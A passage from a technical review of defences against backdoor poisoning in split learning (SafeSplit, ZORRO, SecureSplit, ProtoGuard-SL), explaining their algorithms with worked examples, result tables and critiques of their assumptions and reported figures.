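In this invented example, four clients have each trained once. Client 4, which has just finished, is malicious. With N = 4, N/2 + 1 is 3, so each test accepts three backbones and rejects one. The rotation is a single number for simplicity. The three smallest distances include each backbone's distance of zero from itself, as in SafeSplit's algorithm.

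| Client | Distances to the other three updates | E | RD | R | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 9 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Both |
| 2 | 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | Both |
| 3 | 3, 2, 8 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | Frequency only |
| 4 (malicious) | 9, 8, 8 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.10 | Rotation only |

The server first checks the newest backbone, client 4's, which fails the frequency test. Client 3 is honest, but its backbone fails the rotation test. Client 2's backbone passes both tests, so the server restores it and has client 1, whose turn is next, start from client 2's head and tail.

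Client 1 already has that head and tail, because each client passes on the other clients' recent models along with its own. Every client therefore sees the heads and tails of all the others, though the server never does. Each client signs its own model so that the others can verify where it came from.

The rollback also discards client 3's honest work, at least for this round. SafeSplit doesn't expel anyone, so clients 3 and 4 both get another turn, and client 4 can attack again. With four clients, each test rejects exactly one backbone, so if the malicious one passes, an honest one fails. With ten clients, each test rejects four, even when nobody is attacking.

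### How well SafeSplit works

Rieger and colleagues' main experiments had ten clients, two of them malicious. They used two kinds of trigger. One was a coloured rectangle, and the other was a "semantic" trigger, a feature that already occurs in some pictures, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to them. With the semantic trigger, the model was meant to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds.

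| Dataset and trigger | ASR without defence | ASR with SafeSplit | Main-task accuracy without defence | Main-task accuracy with SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
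| GTSRB (traffic signs), rectangle | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

An ASR of a few per cent doesn't show that a backdoor survived, because a rectangle that hides part of a picture can make even an unattacked model misclassify it. One unattacked model put 946 of 9,000 marked CIFAR-10 pictures in the target class, an ASR of 10.5%.

SafeSplit lowers accuracy even without an attack. After 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, a model reached 69.3% accuracy without SafeSplit and 66.6% with it. Under the semantic attack, the model trained with SafeSplit reached 62.7%, which is 6.6 points below clean, undefended training. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a server that rejects two clients' work also loses what it could have learned from their data. Across the four networks tested under attack on CIFAR-10, SafeSplit lowered accuracy most on VGG11, by 6.7 points.

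Any method that looks for outliers may mistake an honest client with unusual data for a malicious one. In most of these tests, each client drew 80% of its examples from the whole dataset and 20% from a single main class. With a 60–40 division, SafeSplit still reduced the ASR from 44.7% to zero, while accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.5%. With perfectly even data, the ASR fell from 60.7% to zero and accuracy from 69.4% to 68.1%. A hospital that mostly treats one disease would differ from its partners much more than any client in these tests.

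Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how SafeSplit works. These attackers trained their models to look normal on one or both scores, or to stay close to an honest model overall. Some also knew the server's backbone, which a real client would not. The ASR was 0% in every case. Varying the share of poisoned data didn't help the attackers either. The results are encouraging, but the same team designed both the defence and the attacks.

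In another test, malicious clients tried to put the backdoor only in the tail, which the server can't inspect. They trained the tail on poisoned images but didn't send the resulting gradients to the server. The ASR was 0% even without SafeSplit. Rieger and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to change the backbone to plant a backdoor, which seems too general. In the ResNet-18 they normally used on CIFAR-10, the tail was a single layer with 5,130 parameters, so it could respond to a trigger only if the backbone already represented it. A deeper tail would have more capacity to learn a trigger by itself.

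The timing of an attack may matter more, because the gap between honest and malicious scores shrinks as the model approaches its final accuracy. Rieger and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training at that point. A project that keeps training, for example to add new data each month, would have to rely on SafeSplit when the two kinds of score are hardest to tell apart.

### The need for an honest majority

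SafeSplit treats whatever most clients do as normal. Rieger and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker controls at most N/2 − 1 of the N clients, which is four when there are ten. A coordinated majority could make its own updates the norm, and the server would then reject updates from honest clients.

This assumption is reasonable for ten hospitals that have signed a contract with one another. It is harder to justify for the other users Rieger and colleagues consider, who train from mostly anonymous phones, because one person could register many phones, or software that imitates them, and control the majority of clients.

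SafeSplit also depends on an honest server. Rieger and colleagues exclude malicious servers from their study, partly because earlier work had dealt with them. They cite SplitGuard, which detects hijacking during training and would miss an attack like Dullahan.

### ZORRO: clients that check themselves

In ZORRO, each client checks its head and tail for backdoors and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it did so. The server and the next client verify the proof, which doesn't itself reveal the weights. If a malicious client runs the check properly on its poisoned model, the model will probably be rejected. If it doesn't run the check properly, its proof will almost certainly fail, which reveals who cheated.

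The clients pass round a short list of recent models, normally three. Each model consists of a head and a tail. A client's turn has six steps:

1. The client receives the three models, the update that produced each one, and a pointer to the recommended model. It verifies the previous client's proof and compares the models with hashes that the server holds.
2. It trains from the recommended model in the usual way, while the server uses the matching backbone. This produces a fourth model.
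3. It gives each of the four updates U a score, s = ‖DCT_low(U)‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of the low-frequency part.
4. It divides the oldest model's score by β and multiplies the newest model's score by β, where β is 0.7. It drops the model with the highest score and recommends the one with the lowest.
5. It sends the server a hash of its new model and proves to both the server and the next client that it followed steps 3 and 4.
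6. It passes the three remaining models and the pointer to the next client.

The factor β keeps training going by favoring newer models. Suppose the three models on the list have scores of 10, 9 and 10, starting with the oldest, and an honest client adds one with a score of 11. The adjusted scores are 14.3, 9, 10 and 7.7, so the client drops the oldest model and recommends the new one. If the new model is instead poisoned and scores 25, its adjusted score is 17.5 and the client drops it. If it is poisoned and scores 16, its adjusted score is 11.2, so it stays on the list, but the next client won't start from it.

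This explains why the final ASR on Fashion-MNIST was low (1.4%) even though clients dropped a poisoned model in only 59% of the rounds that had one to drop. A poisoned model on the list does harm only if a client trains from it.

ZORRO doesn't need an honest majority because it measures only how large an update is, whereas SafeSplit measures how far an update is from the others. *ZORRO* also reports a test that applied SafeSplit's pairwise comparison to the short list. This gave an ASR of 12.2% and an accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 3.2% and 73.5% for ZORRO's own score.

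The proof covers the scoring and selection of the models, but it doesn't show that the client's labels were true or that the client used the agreed loss. The server can verify only that the client tested the resulting head and tail.

The cosine transform would be slow to compute inside a proof, so ZORRO uses a shortcut. The transform of a square matrix U can be written as D = C·U·Cᵀ, where C is a fixed matrix that everyone knows. The verifier chooses a random vector r, and the client proves that

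D·r = C·(U·(Cᵀ·r))

The two sides always match if D is correct and are very unlikely to match otherwise. The right-hand side needs three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, which take much less computation than multiplying whole matrices. The shortcut made this part of the proof about 100 times faster.

### ZORRO's results and overhead

By default, there were again ten clients, two of them malicious, but the tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet used 100. The trigger was a rectangle, except on Forest Cover Type, a table of data about trees, where it was an elevation above a certain value. The results are averages over three runs.

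| Dataset | ASR, no attack | ASR, attack without defence | ASR, attack with ZORRO | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack with ZORRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 93.3% | 4.5% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| MNIST | 0.2% | 100% | 37.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.2% | 100% | 1.4% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
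| Forest Cover Type | 0.0% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The abstract gives an ASR below 6%, but the MNIST result is far higher. In one of the three runs the ASR was 100%, although the clients had dropped every poisoned model immediately. The researchers suspected that the rectangle made even clean models misclassify digits, so they trained three models without any attack. Each model put every marked digit in a single class, which varied from model to model. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black square, so a clean model never learns how to classify an image with a white mark in the corner. If it puts all the marked digits in the attacker's target class, the ASR is 100% without a backdoor. Any success rate on MNIST, including Dullahan's, should therefore be compared with a clean model's.

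ZORRO also worked against attackers who knew about it and tried to disguise their updates. The ASR was 6.2% in one of these tests and below 4% in the others. Six versions of the attack gave the same ASR and accuracy to two decimal places. This would be expected if no honest client ever started from a poisoned model, because the details of the attack would then not affect the final result.

The results depend heavily on β. With β at 0.5, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 34.9%. With β at 1, clients ignored the newest honest model 90% of the time and accuracy dropped to 23.6%. The only value the paper reports between these is 0.7. A real project would have to choose β without knowing whether any of its clients were malicious, so it could measure β's effect on accuracy but not on the ASR.

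The length of the list matters less. A list of one model gave an ASR of 35.4%, but lists of two to ten models kept it at 5% or below. Longer lists slow training because clients go back to an old model more often, and accuracy fell to 59.0% with 40 models. A short list also means fewer clients see each head and tail.

Generating the proof took less than 10 seconds for a client model with a million parameters, more than any client model in these experiments had. Even with ten million parameters, the proof required less than 200 MB of communication. Generating it used up to 943 MB of memory for the largest client model tested. The researchers compare this with the 860 MB that a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, needed for the training itself, and point out that the training memory is free again by the time the proof starts. However, they timed the proofs on a server with a terabyte of memory,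 so the figures don't show how long a phone would take.

### What ZORRO still assumes

ZORRO removes the limit on the number of malicious clients, but its list must always contain at least one clean model. The argument that it will is by induction. If the list contains a clean model before a turn, and the client drops any new model that is poisoned, the list still contains a clean model afterwards. But the Fashion-MNIST results show that clients don't always drop the poisoned model, so several malicious clients in a row might fill a list of three with poisoned models.

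The defense also needs a clean model to start from, and most of the experiments began with three rounds of honest training to provide one. For projects that can't arrange this, the paper proposes that every client train once from the same random model and that the last client pick the resulting model with the lowest score. In tests where malicious clients trained first, this method chose an honest client's model every time.

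ZORRO also assumes that the server doesn't work with the malicious clients. It relies on the server because the client after a malicious one might be an accomplice who would accept a false proof. It also relies on the threat of exclusion, which is weak if clients are as anonymous as the paper suggests, since an excluded client can return under another name.

Another limitation is that ZORRO inspects only the heads and tails. In the ResNet-18 network, these had about 15,000 parameters, while the backbone had 11 million. Dullahan showed that a backdoor can sit entirely in the backbone and leave the head and tail unchanged, though its attacker was the server. None of the attacks that *ZORRO* describes was confined to the backbone. *ZORRO* recommends adding a server-side check such as SafeSplit, which would cover the backbone but would again require a majority of clients to be honest.

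## Filtering poisoned embeddings: SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL (2026)

SafeSplit and ZORRO look for a backdoor in the model's weights after a client has trained. SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL, both from 2026, instead inspect the embeddings that clients send and drop suspicious ones before the server trains on them. Both were developed for vertical split learning, where the server holds the labels. ProtoGuard-SL's filter needs those labels, but SecureSplit's doesn't use them, so SecureSplit also tests its filter in the U-shaped arrangement.

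### Pulling the embeddings apart

A stealthy trigger like VILLAIN's barely moves an embedding, so poisoned and clean embeddings overlap. SecureSplit, which appeared in January 2026, starts by trying to separate them. The server joins the clients' embeddings of each example into one vector and transforms the vectors in two steps:

1. It compresses each vector to two numbers with UMAP, a standard method for drawing complicated data as a flat map on which close neighbours stay close. This should remove noise that hides the trigger.
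2. It expands the two numbers back to the original length of the vector with a polynomial transformation, which combines them into powers and products.

*SecureSplit* describes the second step as restoring detail that the first one lost. The second step can't recover that detail, because it has only the two numbers to work with, but it can stretch the distances between points. Suppose the clean embeddings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 on one axis of the map and a poisoned one lies at 2. Its distance from the middle of the clean group is 5 times the group's width. If the server cubes every value, the ratio rises to 11.6. Stretching can also make a poisoned embedding stand out less. If the poisoned embedding lies at 0, cubing lowers the ratio from 5 to 1.7.

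In the experiments, the expansion greatly lowered the ASR. When the server kept the half of the original CIFAR-10 vectors nearest to their centre, the ASR was between 45% and 67%, depending on the attack. It was still 42% to 51% after UMAP alone, but only 1% to 4% after UMAP and the expansion.

### The filtering rule

The server finds the centre Λ of the transformed vectors by taking the median at each position. It then finds R, the smallest radius around Λ that takes in at least half of them. Keeping only that half would waste many clean examples, so the server enlarges the radius:

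R_adp = (1 + 1/(α + σ)) · R

Here σ is the variance of the transformed vectors and α is a constant, usually 1.5. The server trains on the vectors within the radius R_adp and drops the rest. The radius grows less when σ is large because poisoned embeddings should raise the variance.

For example, suppose ten vectors lie at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1 and 9.0 from the centre, and only the last is poisoned. R is 2.0. If σ is 2.5, the enlarged radius is 2.5, and the server drops the poisoned vector and three clean ones. If σ is 0.5, the radius is 3.0, and the server drops the poisoned vector and one clean one. *SecureSplit* reports accuracy and ASR but not how many clean examples the filter discards.

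The rule assumes that most of the training data is clean, which is a weaker assumption than SafeSplit's that most clients are honest. In vertical split learning every client contributes to every example, so the rule's assumption could hold even if most clients were malicious, as long as they poisoned few examples. The main tests used a poisoning rate of 1%. At rates up to 10%, the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed below 10%. With three malicious clients out of eight, it was between 4% and 14%.

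Using a single centre for all classes could cause problems when some classes are much rarer than others. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, the fraudulent payments may lie far from the centre simply because they are rare, and the filter might remove most of them. The tests don't cover this case, because all the datasets have classes of equal or similar size. The tests also used batches of 5,000 examples, which gives UMAP plenty of points to map. Bai and colleagues used batches of 128 for VILLAIN, and the filter might be less reliable with so few examples.

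### SecureSplit's results in vertical split learning

The main experiments had four clients, one of them malicious, and covered five attacks. Two were VILLAIN and the BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues. *SecureSplit* names two others after their first authors. The Fu attack infers labels and then overwrites embeddings with a fixed pattern, and the He attack replaces the embeddings of a few known target-class examples with a trigger vector. The fifth is an adaptive attack designed to get past SecureSplit. Each cell shows the ASR without a defence, then with SecureSplit.

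| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CINIC-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76% → 6% | 92% → 2% | 73% → 4% | 77% → 6% |
| Fu | 72% → 5% | 94% → 3% | 67% → 7% | 72% → 7% |
| BadVFL | 47% → 4% | 70% → 3% | 46% → 9% | 43% → 3% |
| He | 72% → 7% | 89% → 4% | 70% → 3% | 65% → 7% |
| Adaptive | 79% → 8% | 94% → 5% | 78% → 7% | 78% → 7% |

Of the seven rival defences, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum discard extreme values or vectors, and HDBSCAN looks for clusters. Differential privacy adds noise to the embeddings. Model pruning and adversarial neuron pruning delete weights from the server's trained layers. VFLIP, designed for vertical federated learning, uses an autoencoder to clean abnormal embeddings. The table gives ranges over the five attacks, and the ASR ranges also cover all four datasets.

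| Defence | ASR | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CINIC-10 | Accuracy, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43–94% | 80–84% | 93–97% | 62–67% | 64–73% |
| Trimmed mean | 40–90% | 74–83% | 87–91% | 55–63% | 54–66% |
| Multi-Krum | 33–65% | 64–77% | 82–91% | 49–62% | 47–62% |
| HDBSCAN | 42–94% | 75–82% | 89–94% | 63–65% | 67–71% |
| Differential privacy | 35–94% | 80–83% | 90–96% | 63–66% | 66–71% |
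| Model pruning | 39–81% | 74–82% | 89–97% | 60–67% | 67–70% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 17–68% | 77–82% | 87–95% | 62–65% | 64–67% |
| VFLIP | 7–32% | 73–76% | 85–94% | 58–69% | 62–69% |
| SecureSplit | 2–9% | 83–87% | 96–98% | 66–70% | 72–75% |

Only VFLIP comes close on ASR, and it lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points. SecureSplit's accuracy is almost implausibly high. It is usually higher than with no defence, even though the filter discards training data and only 1% of that data was poisoned. The CIFAR-10 model also beat the 81.3% that Pu and colleagues got from an unattacked ResNet50, even though it used only fully connected layers, which normally do much worse on photographs than convolutional ones.

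The adaptive attack's results are also puzzling. The attacker searches for the strongest trigger that still falls within R_adp, so the filter should let the poisoned embeddings through. An ASR of 8% on CIFAR-10 would then mean that such a trigger is too weak to plant a backdoor. But the same attack reached 79% without a defence, presumably with a stronger trigger. If so, the ASR fell from 79% to 8% because the filter limits how strong the trigger can be, not because it catches poisoned embeddings.

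### Why SafeSplit did worse in the re-run

For the U-shaped test, SecureSplit placed the filter between the client's head and the server's backbone. The test used ten clients, two of them malicious, as in SafeSplit's experiments, and included SafeSplit for comparison.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, SafeSplit | ASR, VFLIP | ASR, SecureSplit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SafeSplit | Accuracy, SecureSplit |
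|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 32% | 38% | 4% | 67% | 66% | 68% |
| ImageNette | 72% | 15% | 29% | 6% | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| MNIST | 92% | 23% | 16% | 5% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| CINIC-10 | 87% | 27% | 18% | 8% | 65% | 60% | 67% |

Rieger and colleagues had reported an ASR of at most 0.3% for SafeSplit on CIFAR-10 and zero on MNIST. *SecureSplit* doesn't explain the gap.

The division of data between clients is an unlikely cause. Rieger and colleagues tried three levels of unevenness in this division, and SafeSplit brought the ASR to zero at all three. The undefended accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also nearly the same in the two papers (67% and 66.6%), which suggests that the data was divided similarly.

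A lighter attack is a more plausible explanation. Rieger and colleagues never tested SafeSplit with less than 25% of a malicious client's data poisoned, and their usual attack seems to have poisoned 75%. If the re-run kept SecureSplit's usual rate of 1% of all examples, each of the two malicious clients would have poisoned only about 5% of its data. That should change the backbone less and make the attack harder for SafeSplit to detect.

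A low rate would also help explain SecureSplit's success. Clients in the U-shaped arrangement take turns, so during a malicious client's turn every embedding comes from that client. If 75% of them were poisoned, the median would lie among the poisoned embeddings and the filter would tend to remove the clean ones. SecureSplit could avoid this by pooling embeddings from several turns, but the clients' heads change between turns, and the paper doesn't describe pooling them.

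The timing of the poisoning may also have mattered. It begins at round 80 of 120 in SecureSplit's other experiments, and SafeSplit is weakest once a model approaches its final accuracy.

SecureSplit may also have used a different version of SafeSplit, because it cites the conference paper, which contains the wrong formula for the rotation score. Its undefended MNIST model was 95% accurate, compared with 98.7% in Rieger and colleagues' experiments, so the networks or training settings probably differed too.

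Choosing between these explanations would require the poisoning rate, the starting round and the code for the re-run. The figures are a reason to test SafeSplit against light and late attacks, but they don't show that it fails under the conditions its designers chose.

### ProtoGuard-SL: comparing each embedding with its class

In April 2026, Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGuard-SL*, proposed a filter that treats each class separately. (Zhihao Dou, the first author of *SecureSplit*, is a co-author.) They reason that clean embeddings of one class resemble the other classes in a consistent way. Pictures of cats, for instance, should all be somewhat closer to dogs than to ships. A trigger may leave an embedding in a normal-looking place but disturb this pattern. The filter has four steps:

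1. For each class c, the server computes a prototype p_c, which is the median at each position of all embeddings E_k with the label c.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each embedding and every prototype. This gives a consistency vector, v_k = (cos(E_k, p_1), …, cos(E_k, p_C)), where C is the number of classes.
3. It takes the median consistency vector μ_c of each class and scores each embedding by its distance from the one for its own class, s_k = ‖v_k − μ_c‖.
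4. It ranks the scores within each class and drops the embeddings with the highest ones.

Suppose two classes, cats and ships, have prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the typical consistency vector for ships is also (0, 1). An embedding (7, 24) labeled "ship" has the consistency vector (0.28, 0.96) and a score of 0.28. Another embedding labeled "ship", (3, 4), has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a score of 0.63, so the server would drop it before the first.

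The fourth step uses a p-value:

p_k = (number of embeddings in the class with a score of at least s_k, plus 1) / (class size + 1)

The server keeps an embedding if p_k > α, where α is unrelated to SecureSplit's α. Shui and colleagues call this conformal filtering, but conformal methods usually compare new data with a clean reference set. Here the reference set is the class itself, including any poisoned members, so the p-value is only a rank. The server therefore removes a fraction of roughly α from every class, even without an attack. The default α of 0.5 discards about half of the training data.

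Shui and colleagues tested the filter with four clients, one of them malicious, and a poisoning rate of 5%. They used three attacks, VILLAIN, BadVFL and the He attack, which they call SplitNN. The ranges cover all three. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, VFLIP | ASR, ProtoGuard-SL | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, VFLIP | Accuracy, ProtoGuard-SL |
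|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89–95% | 28–35% | 3–6% | 77–80% | 65–72% | 83–85% |
| SVHN | 94–95% | 27–33% | 4–7% | 78–83% | 69–76% | 85–87% |
| Bank Marketing | 90–95% | 35–39% | 5–8% | 82–84% | 69–73% | 82–86% |

About 88% of the customers in the Bank Marketing dataset turned the bank's offer down, so a model that always predicted a refusal would score higher than the accuracy Shui and colleagues report, unless they balanced the classes first. They also left SecureSplit out of the comparison, although they cite it.

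The filter depends heavily on α. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| α (approximate share removed) | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46–69% | 74–82% |
| 0.5 | 3–6% | 83–85% |
| 0.7 | 4–7% | 82–83% |
| 0.9 | 3–9% | 52–57% |

The jump between 0.3 and 0.5 may depend on how much of the target class was poisoned. VILLAIN poisons only examples of that class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If the 5% rate refers to the whole dataset, half of the class was poisoned. Removing 30% of the class would then leave many poisoned examples, while removing 50% could take out nearly all of them. A real server wouldn't know how much of a class was poisoned, so it would have to choose a high α and accept the loss of data. It is harder to explain why accuracy under VILLAIN was 80% with no filter, 74% when the server removed about 30% of the data, and 83% when it removed half.

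### Filtering without labels in the U-shaped arrangement

ProtoGuard-SL needs the labels for the prototypes, the scores and the ranking, but the server in U-shaped split learning doesn't have them. Shui and colleagues excluded SafeSplit from their tests because its setting was incompatible with theirs. If the clients sent their labels to the server, they would give up the privacy that the U-shaped setup is meant to protect. The server could cluster the embeddings instead, but the clusters would show only which embeddings are similar, not which labels the client gave them. When Shui and colleagues removed the class-by-class treatment from their filter, the ASR on CIFAR-10 rose to between 19% and 27%, but a version that uses no labels remains untested.

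SecureSplit can run without labels, but it can detect only what shows in the embedding. In vertical split learning the attacker has to work through the embedding because it can't change the labels, but a malicious client in the U-shaped arrangement can change them. In Rieger and colleagues' semantic backdoor, for example, the pictures of cars in front of stripes and their embeddings are genuine, and only the label "bird" is false. SecureSplit would probably keep these embeddings unless striped backgrounds were unusual in themselves. If the server had the labels, ProtoGuard-SL could detect that these "birds" resembled cars. *SecureSplit* doesn't name the trigger in its U-shaped test, so its low ASR there may apply only to visible marks such as the coloured rectangle.

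Both filters also assume an honest server, because the server runs them. A malicious server could skip the filter, and the clients would have no direct way to tell. It could also run the filter as designed and still carry out Dullahan, because the embeddings it receives in that attack are all genuine.
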